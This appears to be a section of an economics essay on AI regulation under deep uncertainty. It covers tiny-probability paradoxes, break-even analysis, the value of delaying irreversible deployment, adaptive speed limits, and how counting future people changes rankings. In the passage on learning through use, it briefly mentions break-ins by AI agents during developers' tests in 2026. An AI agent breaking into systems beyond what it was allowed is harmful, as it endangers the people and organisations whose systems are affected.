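Many people feel that a minute probability should not decide a policy. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this intuition is hard to turn into a rule. They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are hard to accept.

Suppose someone can have a good outcome for certain, or trade it for a 99 percent chance of one ten times as good. The trade seems worth making. But if they keep accepting such trades, each of which multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the prize by ten, their chance of getting anything after 2,000 trades is about two in a billion.

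A person who accepts every trade, and prefers the final gamble to the original certainty, has given up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. A person who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they won't take a tiny extra risk even for an enormous improvement in the prize. Someone who accepts each trade but still prefers the original certainty to the final gamble has non-transitive preferences. A government with such preferences could find the licence better than audits, the pause better than the licence and audits better than the pause, which would leave it unable to rank the three options.

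In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis calls it unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper to avoid being hit by a car. It is reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win.

Applied to losses, the dismal theorem is reckless, since it implies that almost any sacrifice is worth making to remove a tiny chance of ruin. Capping the loss avoids this but is timid. Hardly anyone would prefer a 1.00 percent chance that everyone dies to a 1.01 percent chance that half the population does. But an analyst who caps the loss at the death of half the population must prefer it, because the two disasters then count as equally bad and the first is slightly less likely.

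Another common proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. According to a *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this protects people against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no weapon and no evidence promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the danger. A regulator that ignores any risk below one in a million will ignore a thousand AI projects that each carry a risk of one in two million, although their combined risk is about one in 2,000. Weitzman also thought it arbitrary to set a small, imprecise probability to precisely zero.

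This paradox is a weak objection to the rules in the four-option example, which lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points. It matters a great deal for anyone who thinks the licence would lower that chance by only one in a million. The licence would then be worth its cost of 4 only if the loss were at least 4 million (40,000 years' output), while the deaths of everyone now alive come to 11,500 in the same units. The case for the licence would have to rest on a far larger loss, such as the lives of people not yet born, and could be called reckless.

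### Break-even analysis

Analysts who can't estimate how much a rule would reduce the danger can calculate how much it would *have* to. This is break-even analysis, which some regulators already use when they cannot estimate a rule's benefits. The cut in probability that a stricter rule needs, compared with a weaker one, is

required cut = extra cost / loss from a catastrophe

The licence costs 3.5 more than audits. To justify that when the loss is 1,000, it must lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.35 percentage points more than audits would. The original example used 0.6 points, well above this threshold. If the loss is 11,500, the threshold falls to 0.03 points, or about 1 in 3,300.

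The licence has to be compared with the best alternative. Against no new rule, it needs a cut of only 0.4 points to offset its cost of 4. But audits achieve the same cut at a cost of 0.5, so a licence that only just passed this test would leave people 3.5 worse off than audits would.

The method is attractive under deep uncertainty because the required cut in risk can be calculated without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. But that likelihood affects whether the cut is credible, since a rule can't remove more risk than there is. The table shows the share of the risk remaining under audits that the licence would have to remove.

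| Loss from a catastrophe | Risk left under audits: 0.16% | 1.6% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | impossible | 44% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | impossible | 22% | 2.2% |
| 11,500 | 19% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

For someone who counts the deaths of a whole population and thinks the risk is at least 1.6 percent, the licence is better than audits even if it removes only a fiftieth of the risk that audits leave. Such a person could be very unsure of the probabilities and still choose the licence with some confidence. If the loss is 1,000 and the risk is 0.16 percent, no licence could remove enough risk to be better than audits. In the other cases, the choice depends on how well licensing would work.

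An analyst can break that judgement into parts. Suppose that the regulator would recognise a dangerous system half the time, that in 70 percent of those cases the company would have gone ahead if it had needed only an audit and not a licence, and that in 60 percent of those a refusal would prevent the catastrophe instead of moving it to another country. Multiplying the three gives 21 percent, just short of the 22 percent needed in the middle of the table. If a refusal would prevent the catastrophe only 20 percent of the time, because developers would usually move abroad, the result falls to 7 percent. These figures are invented, and an analyst who wanted the licence to pass could easily choose slightly higher ones. But people can look for evidence on whether companies ignore auditors or move abroad to avoid a regulator, which they cannot do for the probability of extinction.

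## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A government that keeps a powerful AI system off the market this year can still allow it next year, when people know more, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has released. The rankings so far have left out this difference by treating each choice as final. Comparing only "deploy now" with "never deploy" also leaves it out, and so undervalues the options that keep later choices open.

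Economists first proved the value of waiting with examples about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. People can still build the road later if they wait, but they cannot bring back the forest once it is destroyed. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Their calculation omits quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing an irreversible choice because people can use what they learn in the meantime.

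### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a company wants to deploy a new AI system that nobody could later withdraw. There is a 90 percent chance that the system is safe and would raise social welfare by 20, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and would lower social welfare by 150. A year's delay multiplies both the gain and the loss by 0.9.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
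| Never deploy | none | 0 |
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 3 | 2.7 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the system is safe | 0.9 × (0.9 × 20) | 16.2 |

A now-or-never comparison favours deployment, because 3 is more than 0. Waiting a year and then deploying the system only if it is safe is worth 16.2, more than five times as much. The quasi-option value is 16.2 minus 2.7, or 13.5, and comes entirely from avoiding the loss of 150 in the one case out of ten where the system is dangerous.

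A year of tests would rarely settle the matter. If r is the chance that the year would reveal a danger that exists, and the tests never give false alarms, then

value of waiting = 2.7 + 13.5r

This is more than 3 when r is above 2.2 percent, so waiting is better even if the tests would miss the danger 97 times out of 100. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a business should build a plant only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. Here the cost of delay is 0.3 and the expected value of learning is 13.5r.

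False alarms raise the threshold for r considerably. If a safe system has a 5 percent chance of failing the tests, and the company abandons it for good when it fails, r must be above 8 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, r must be above 14 percent.

How long it is best to wait also depends on how fast people learn. Suppose each year of waiting has the same chance of revealing a danger that earlier years missed.

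| Chance of revealing the danger each year | Best delay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 3 |
| 3% | 2 years | 3.1 |
| 10% | 5 years | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3 years | 11.8 |
| 90% | 1 year | 14.9 |

The best delay is longest when learning is neither very fast nor very slow. When learning is fast, a year settles most of the question. When it is very slow, another year of delay soon loses more than the learning gains. Waiting forever is not best in any of these cases. The loss from delay might also be far more than a tenth a year if sick people would die before a cure arrived, which is one reason the best date for superintelligence depends on whose lives count.

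In the four-option example, the pause scores 4 less than the licence. With a loss of 1,000, the two would score the same if what people learned during the pause cut the later risk by another 0.4 percentage points. But the 0.6 percent risk under the pause may already reflect that learning. If so, adding a quasi-option value would count the same benefit twice.

### When waiting loses

If only deployment can reveal the danger, waiting a year provides no information about it. Waiting is then worth 2.7, less than deploying now. Whether a small trial helps depends on the kind of danger. A trial on a twentieth of the users is useful if it would do only a twentieth of the harm, because it can reveal the danger with much less damage than full deployment. But if even one copy of a dangerous system would cause the whole loss of 150, the trial risks the same loss as full deployment and brings only a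 small part of the benefit in its first year.

A rival may also act during the delay, but this is a strong argument against waiting mainly when waiting would reveal little. Suppose a foreign company might release an equally risky system within the year. The home country would get half the benefit if that system proved safe and bear the full loss if it did not, so the rival's release would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150, or −6, to the home country. If deploying now is still worth 3, waiting for full information is better unless the rival is more than 59 percent likely to act. If a year of tests would reveal the danger only 10 percent of the time, that threshold falls to about 10 percent.

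### Rules can be irreversible too

A safety rule may also commit society to costs that it cannot recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes how such costs favour waiting, while irreversible harm favours acting early. If a government makes power stations install expensive filters and later learns that the pollution was harmless, nobody gets the money back. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the value of waiting to find out, which biases it in favour of the rule. It also ignores the value of preventing damage that people could not undo if the pollution proved harmful, which biases it against the rule, and which bias is larger depends on the case.

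In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can pay a one-off cost to end all emissions of a pollutant. The harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the present value of the harm it would prevent equals the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until that harm is larger by the factor

γ / (γ − 1)

If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ (gamma) is

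γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is now the discount rate and σ (sigma) measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the factor is 1.4 if σ is 10 percent, 2 if it is 20 percent and 3.7 if it is 40 percent. So a rule might have to promise benefits of twice its cost before it was worth adopting at once.

The factor does not depend on how long the pollutant lasts. In this version, Pindyck assumes that every unit does the same harm regardless of how much pollution is already there, so polluting today does not change what a later rule could achieve. The factor is therefore unsuitable if damage is expected to accelerate as the total grows. Pindyck also cites a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning justifies lower emissions now if the rule has no unrecoverable costs, but may justify either higher or lower emissions if it does.

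A rule that needs little investment can still be hard to reverse for political reasons. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims groups political inflexibility with sunk costs and reports that their combined effect is often larger than that of irreversible environmental damage. If that holds for AI, a government should worry about locking itself into a bad licensing system as well as about the release of a bad model.

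The four-option example can include this worry. The licence costs 3.5 more than audits and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a further 0.6 percentage points. Suppose that 0.6 is the average of two equally likely values, 1.1 and 0.1, and that evidence from a country with a similar licence will show within a year which is correct. The licence is better than audits by 7.5 if the further cut is 1.1 points, and worse by 2.5 if it is 0.1. A tenth of the licence's costs and benefits fall in the first year.

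| Choice | Expected lead over audits |
|---|---|
| Permanent licence now | 2.5 |
| Audits now, then a licence only if the evidence is good | 3.4 |
| Licence now, with repeal after a year if the evidence is bad | 3.6 |

Waiting is better than a permanent licence, but a licence that the government can repeal is better than both. If half of the costs and benefits fell in the first year, waiting would be worth only 1.9, less than either kind of licence. The example supports writing an expiry date into the law, although Sims's point about politics suggests that governments may find it hard to let such a law lapse.

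### When better information calls for less caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more about a danger later is often not a reason to be more careful now. In its model, people consume a good in two periods, and the good may turn out to be toxic. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption. Between the two periods, scientists report on how toxic the good is.

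The coming report has two effects on how much people should consume in the first period. They can adjust once they know more, so they need to sacrifice less now. But their later consumption will also vary with what the report says, and cautious people prepare for a more variable future by consuming less now. Prudence here measures how much extra people save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion.

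With constant utility curvature η, prudence is (η + 1)/c and risk aversion is η/c, where c is consumption. The condition therefore holds only when η is below 1. At η = 1, better science makes no difference to consumption today, and at higher values it justifies consuming more. Better information makes people better off later on average, so an extra unit saved for them is worth less. When η is above 1, this effect outweighs the better use they could make of that unit. Economists often put η above 1.

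An earlier theorem by the economist Larry Epstein explains why the prospect of better information can justify either less or more consumption today. Better information spreads people's later beliefs further apart, since some will get good news and others bad. The effect of a little more consumption today on future welfare depends on those beliefs. If a graph of that effect against beliefs curves downward, spreading the beliefs lowers the average effect, and people should consume less now. If the graph curves upward, they should consume more.

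The 1974 results still hold in the cases they cover. Waiting is reliably beneficial when a decision is all-or-nothing and affects later choices only by removing one of them. The benefit is less certain when each extra unit used today adds to the harm people may suffer later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper published by Resources for the Future, argues that irreversibility justifies caution more widely than economists had recognised. But it confirms that the effect fails when people strongly dislike moving consumption from one period to another, which in the usual models goes with a high η. Gollier and Treich similarly conclude that the advice to keep more options open under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis. Publishing an AI model's weights resembles the all-or-nothing decision to build Henry's road, while society's growing dependence on AI is probably closer to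 the toxic good, where harm can build up with use.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have harmful uses that come to light in a disaster at an unknown date. When that happens, some sectors can switch back and others are stuck with the damage. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. Society should let a sector switch when

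extra output now > p × λ × s × loss if stuck

where p is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is, and s is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss if stuck includes all later damage and lost output.

In their numerical case, p starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors would be stuck. A disaster would cause damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If no disaster occurs, p falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

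| Years from the start | Sectors that should have switched, growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | all | 58% |
| 60 | all | all |

Adoption is very slow at first and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. After the early years, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, and that a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

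That result is fragile because it depends on damage growing with the technology. If the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth always calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The result also reverses in sectors where the technology would remain worth using even after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman think the assumption of growing damage fits AI better. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, which do more harm when the tools are better. It is less clear for extinction, which a more capable system might make more likely but could not make more complete.

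The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the future of a technology that grows by 3.8 percent is worth 500 times its current yearly output, compared with about 71 times at growth of 2.6 percent. As growth approaches the discount rate, this value goes to infinity and optimal adoption falls to zero. The advice to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly therefore comes partly from the near-infinite future values that made other rankings unreliable.

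Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differed by sector could correct this, but a uniform tax might not, since the most harmful uses may be the most profitable. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and lucrative for social media platforms. A government that can't set a separate tax for every sector could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than leaving companies alone whenever companies bear less than the full damage in every sector.

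### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger simply as time passes, and learns just as fast whether it uses the technology everywhere or nowhere. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this lab learning and asks what changes if people can discover harms only by using AI.

He uses two periods. In the first, society adopts AI at a scale x between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period is also x, so full adoption always reveals the truth. If society can reverse its adoption, it should try AI at full scale whenever the chance of harm is below

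(1 + k)b / (d + kb)

where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage and k is the discount factor. The earlier deployment case fits this model if its values are read as yearly amounts. The benefit is then 20, the damage is 170 (which turns a gain of 20 into a loss of 150) and k is 0.9.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
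|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | full adoption | full adoption | full adoption |
| 10% | full adoption | full adoption | 61% at first |
| 13% | none | full adoption | 44% at first |
| 18% | none | full adoption | none |
| 25% | none | none | none |

When adoption is reversible, learning through use makes it worth trying AI at a 13 or 18 percent chance of harm, even though the expected result in the first year is a loss. When adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what society would otherwise have done. At 10 percent it would have adopted AI everywhere, and learning gives it a reason to hold some back. At 13 percent it would have adopted none, and learning gives it a reason to start. (The manuscript prints higher cut-offs than the ones behind this table, but at those levels Gans's own payoff formula gives adoption an expected loss.)

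The prospect of learning from lab research does not encourage early adoption. If adoption is reversible, that prospect does not affect the first-period decision, because society can use the results whatever it chose earlier. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of lab results can only be a reason to wait.

So it matters which kind of learning applies to each danger. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the test, but badly where harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless for weeks and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. The line between the two kinds of learning is also not always clear, since the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened during developers' tests.

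Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people could survive and study. His case for early use assumes that harm is proportional to the scale of adoption and that society can respond after seeing it. A catastrophe could violate these assumptions. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, full adoption still reveals how harmful the technology is, but no one can then use that knowledge.

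He also finds that learning through use and investment in limiting harm can substitute for each other. A country with good cyber defences and generous unemployment benefits loses less if AI goes wrong, so it has less need to find out early whether it will.

### Adaptive speed limits

In practice people learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, and an AI company usually knows more about its system than the government does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how to regulate such a company. In their model, the company decides how far to scale up a technology over time and can never scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society. Both the company and the regulator learn about it as the scale increases and as time passes, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator. But the company cares less about harm to others or gains more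 from success than the regulator does.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which sets the highest scale the company may reach by each date. The company can go slower without penalty. This limit is separate from the licence's risk ceiling, which limits the probability of catastrophe. To set the speed limit, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the company itself with only the information it has, and it revises the limit as it learns more.

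The deployment case shows why this works. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of danger at 10 percent and allows deployment, which is worth 3 to society. The company would bear only a third of the harm, so it wants to deploy as long as it thinks the chance is below 29 percent. If its private tests lead it to hold back, it must therefore put the chance at 29 percent or more, well above the 12 percent at which society would want it to stop.

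Suppose the tests will put the chance of danger at 40 percent in one case out of five and at 2.5 percent in the other four. The company holds back in the first case, and the expected value to society rises from 3 to 12.6. If the tests are too weak to change the company's mind, it deploys and the expected value stays at 3. The company's private knowledge can only help, whatever form it takes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator could not do better even by running the company itself.

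They also prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to replace. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may scale up or hold back to influence them. If a scheme keeps the guarantee but pays the company to move toward the limit, the regulator would later want to replace it with one that has flatter payments, so that the company would be more willing to stop.

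The guarantee depends on the company being at least as willing to take risks as society. Suppose the company would bear all the harm, perhaps through lawsuits, but receive only a third of the benefit. It would then refuse to deploy whenever the chance of danger was above about 4 percent, and society would lose useful systems. A speed limit could not fix that, because it can only slow a company down.

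The model also includes only one company. If a rival abroad is not subject to the limit, going slower may no longer help society, and the proof does not cover this case. The worst case accounts for everything the company might know or want, but not for the regulator's own mistakes. If the true chance of danger is 15 percent and the regulator believes it is 10, the limit allows a deployment with an expected value of −5.5. The policy therefore depends on the same probabilities that nobody can estimate with confidence.

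Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by assuming that a bad technology can become good at some rate, which may be lower at a larger scale. An adaptive limit is still the best policy in their model, although the right path changes. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how a government could enforce them.

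They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. The lessons learned are a good argument for learning through use, but the lack of significant harm is weak evidence that the call was premature, since even the risky deployment in the earlier example turns out well nine times out of ten.

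### Options lost and things lost

Quasi-option value measures what people lose when they can no longer act on new knowledge, but not the loss of the irreplaceable thing itself. If everyone already knew exactly how much Henry's forest was worth and how useful the road would be, they would have nothing left to learn. The quasi-option value of sparing the forest would then be zero, even though the forest would still be irreplaceable.

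A society can also lose valuable options without destroying anything people care about. Gans notes that military needs shaped early choices about nuclear power, and the industry stayed on that path even though other choices might have been safer. He suggests that governments fund research on several kinds of AI so that they have an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful.

Analysts should count the lack of a substitute as part of the size of the loss. In the deployment case, if something irreplaceable were at risk and the right figure for the loss were 200 rather than 150, deploying now would be worth −2, and a government should refuse even if it expected to learn nothing by waiting. Finding that figure is hard because the people affected might not accept any sum of money as compensation. But adding a quasi-option value would not solve that problem, and it would give the wrong answer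 whenever the government would learn nothing by waiting.

Human extinction would end every later choice and destroy everything people value, so both considerations apply. Their relative importance depends on whether people can learn about the danger in time. Pindyck describes a model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which a catastrophe may strike at any moment and reduce welfare to zero forever, and more pollution makes it more likely. He notes that this kind of uncertainty raises the effective discount rate but otherwise has very little effect on the timing of policy. People in that model know the yearly chance of catastrophe but get no warning, so the case for prevention depends entirely on how bad the catastrophe would be. If tests or smaller accidents could reveal the danger first, there would be a further reason to wait, and its strength would depend on how likely such a warning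 was.

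## Whether people who do not yet exist count

How bad extinction would be depends partly on whether the loss includes people who would otherwise have been born. The figure of 11,500 in the four-option example counts only the deaths of people now alive. Much of the philosophical debate about future people goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Two views of future people

On the total view, the best outcome has the most welfare, added up over everyone who ever lives. A happy life in 2500 counts as much as an equally happy one now. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Failing to create people harms no one on this view, because people who are never born miss nothing. The strictest version counts only people alive today, while others also include everyone who will exist whatever we decide.

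The person-affecting view fits the common belief that morality is about helping people rather than producing as much welfare as possible. A couple who decide against having a child don't seem to have done anything comparable to letting a child die, even if their child would have been happy.

The main difficulty is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and any large policy changes who meets whom and when. Suppose a government uses up natural resources, so that people live better for a century and much worse afterwards. Those who live later would never have existed under a more careful policy, and their lives are still worth living. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them, yet nearly everyone thinks it is wrong.

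The total view explains why it is wrong, since the careful policy produces more welfare no matter who enjoys it. But the total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each has a total of 1,000 billion. A world of 1,100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, has a total of 1,100 billion and therefore ranks higher. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided both problems and did not find one in that book.

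The total view matters for the AI rules in the four-option example because, on that view, large enough numbers of people can outweigh anything else, and the number of possible future people is enormous. None of these rules involves trading good lives for a larger number of poor ones.

### Why extinction divides the two views

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99 percent war. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that 100 times as many will live later if humanity survives, and that the survivors of the 99 percent war eventually rebuild.

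| Share of humanity killed | Lives lost, counting people now alive | Lives lost, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 7.92 billion |
| 100% | 8 billion | 808 billion |

Extinction is 1 percent worse than a war that kills 99 percent of people if only the living count, but about a hundred times worse on the total view, which also counts people who do not yet exist.

The two views differ much less about a loss that society can recover from. If a cyberattack destroyed a year's output and the economy then recovered, about as many people would live in later centuries as without the attack. Most of the harm would fall on people already alive, and both views count them.

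### Discounting money and discounting lives

Economists usually give future benefits less weight, and they have two different reasons for doing so. A standard formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds them together:

discount rate on consumption = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and η is utility curvature, so ηg reflects that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. The other term, ρ, discounts welfare itself only because it comes later. If ρ is 1 percent, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent.

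The growth term is a good reason to discount future money but not future deaths. People who are twice as rich don't lose less when they die, and they will usually pay more to stay alive. An analyst who discounts deaths at the full 5 percent therefore has to defend the entire rate as a discount on welfare.

Discounting welfare merely because it occurs in the future is hard to justify. A person may prefer pleasure now to pleasure later, but a discount applied across generations gives people's welfare less weight because they are born later. Ramsey rejected such a discount in 1928. A better reason for a small discount is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit, although a model with a separate survival term already accounts for that risk.

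The choice of discount rate matters a great deal over long periods. At 5 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 1.05^500, or about 39 billion, deaths in 500 years, which is nearly five times the world's present population.

| Yearly discount on welfare | Deaths in 500 years that equal one today | Share of all future welfare that comes after the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 92% |
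| 1% | 145 | 45% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 21% |
| 5% | 39 billion | 2% |

The last column assumes that population and welfare stay constant. An analyst who discounts welfare at 5 percent will therefore reach nearly the same ranking as one who ignores people born after this century, without arguing that those people don't count.

### When should the living want superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that future generations make extinction uniquely bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves them out and asks when people alive today should want companies to launch AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares the living to a patient considering risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

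His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People have on average about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

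This is true whenever x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if it also made life twice as good.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting is costly because 2.5 percent of people are assumed to die each year. In this version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

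(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the present death rate, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it reaches 19 percent. If it falls by half each year, they should hold out for 3.4 percent. As with learning during a delay, the longest waits come when progress is neither very fast nor very slow, provided that the risk starts high.

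The next table adds Bostrom's other considerations one at a time, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year. The waiting times come from Bostrom, and the last column applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| What the model includes | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch in the 50% case | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
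|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| Plus life twice as good afterwards | none | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| Plus a falling value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

Discounting alone lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. People want the launch sooner if life will be better after it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for it. The last row assumes that an extra decade is worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390, which makes people somewhat more cautious. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics.

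In a more detailed model, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one case the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until the system arrives. Once it arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for a little under four months, 25 percent for the next year and 10 percent for the five years after that. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause lasts under four months and leaves a risk of about 8 percent. If society can speed up development, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 10 percent.

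Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this example, it means launching four years earlier but raising extinction risk by about 2 percentage points.

### The limits Bostrom sets

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. It also treats the launch date as something society can choose, although nobody controls it.

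A badly designed pause could make things worse. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again later, when it would help more. Development could move to military programmes or less careful countries. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously sudden once it ended. The pause might also never end. Bostrom is less worried about a developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

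The best launch date also differs among people alive today. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, then under Bostrom's basic formula someone with five years left should accept a launch at a risk of 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom thinks that giving more weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since they tend to be old, sick or poor. Someone who thinks that life beyond about seventy adds little would prefer a later launch, but he suspects that this belief reflects the bad health of old people today. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, everyone could wait longer.

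### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people alive today care about what happens after they die. He cares about future generations, so a model of his interests that leaves this out is inaccurate. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20 percent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Readers raised similar points in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom agreed that people want their children to be happy, which favours waiting, but noted that they also want their parents to be happy, which favours speed. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in a separate analysis that he had set aside.

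That reply is a large concession, because a living person's interests can include a wish for humanity to continue, and even a modest wish of this kind delays the best launch date considerably. In the basic model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about their own lifespans launch after 9.4 years at a risk of 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 percent.

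One reader compared the paper's ethical stance to a sociopath's and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom had already said in the discussion that he doesn't endorse the stance as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and he thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He replied that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste, and they leave debts to their successors.

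The reader accepted that governments favour the living, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and it matters because even a very small weight on future people can change the ranking. Another participant doubted that the public cares much, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". But birth rates mostly show how many children people want to raise, and someone who wants none may still want humanity to survive.

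Häggström also complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless policy based on the paper by saying he was only exploring one perspective. When a reader in the online discussion predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support going faster, Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

### How counting future people reverses the ranking

Suppose that AI would end all deaths from disease and ageing, about 60 million a year among 8 billion people. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion, so for the living the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by

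60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If future people count too, extinction costs more lives while the cost of delay stays the same.

| Who counts | Lives lost in extinction | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 0.75 points |
| The living and as many future people | 16 billion | 0.375 points |
| The living and 100 times as many future people | 808 billion | 0.007 points |
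| Everyone in Bostrom's 2013 estimate | 10 quadrillion | 0.0000006 points |

The last row is based on Bostrom's 2013 claim, quoted by Häggström, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies that at least 10 quadrillion lives are at stake. The thresholds in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a million only because they count different people.

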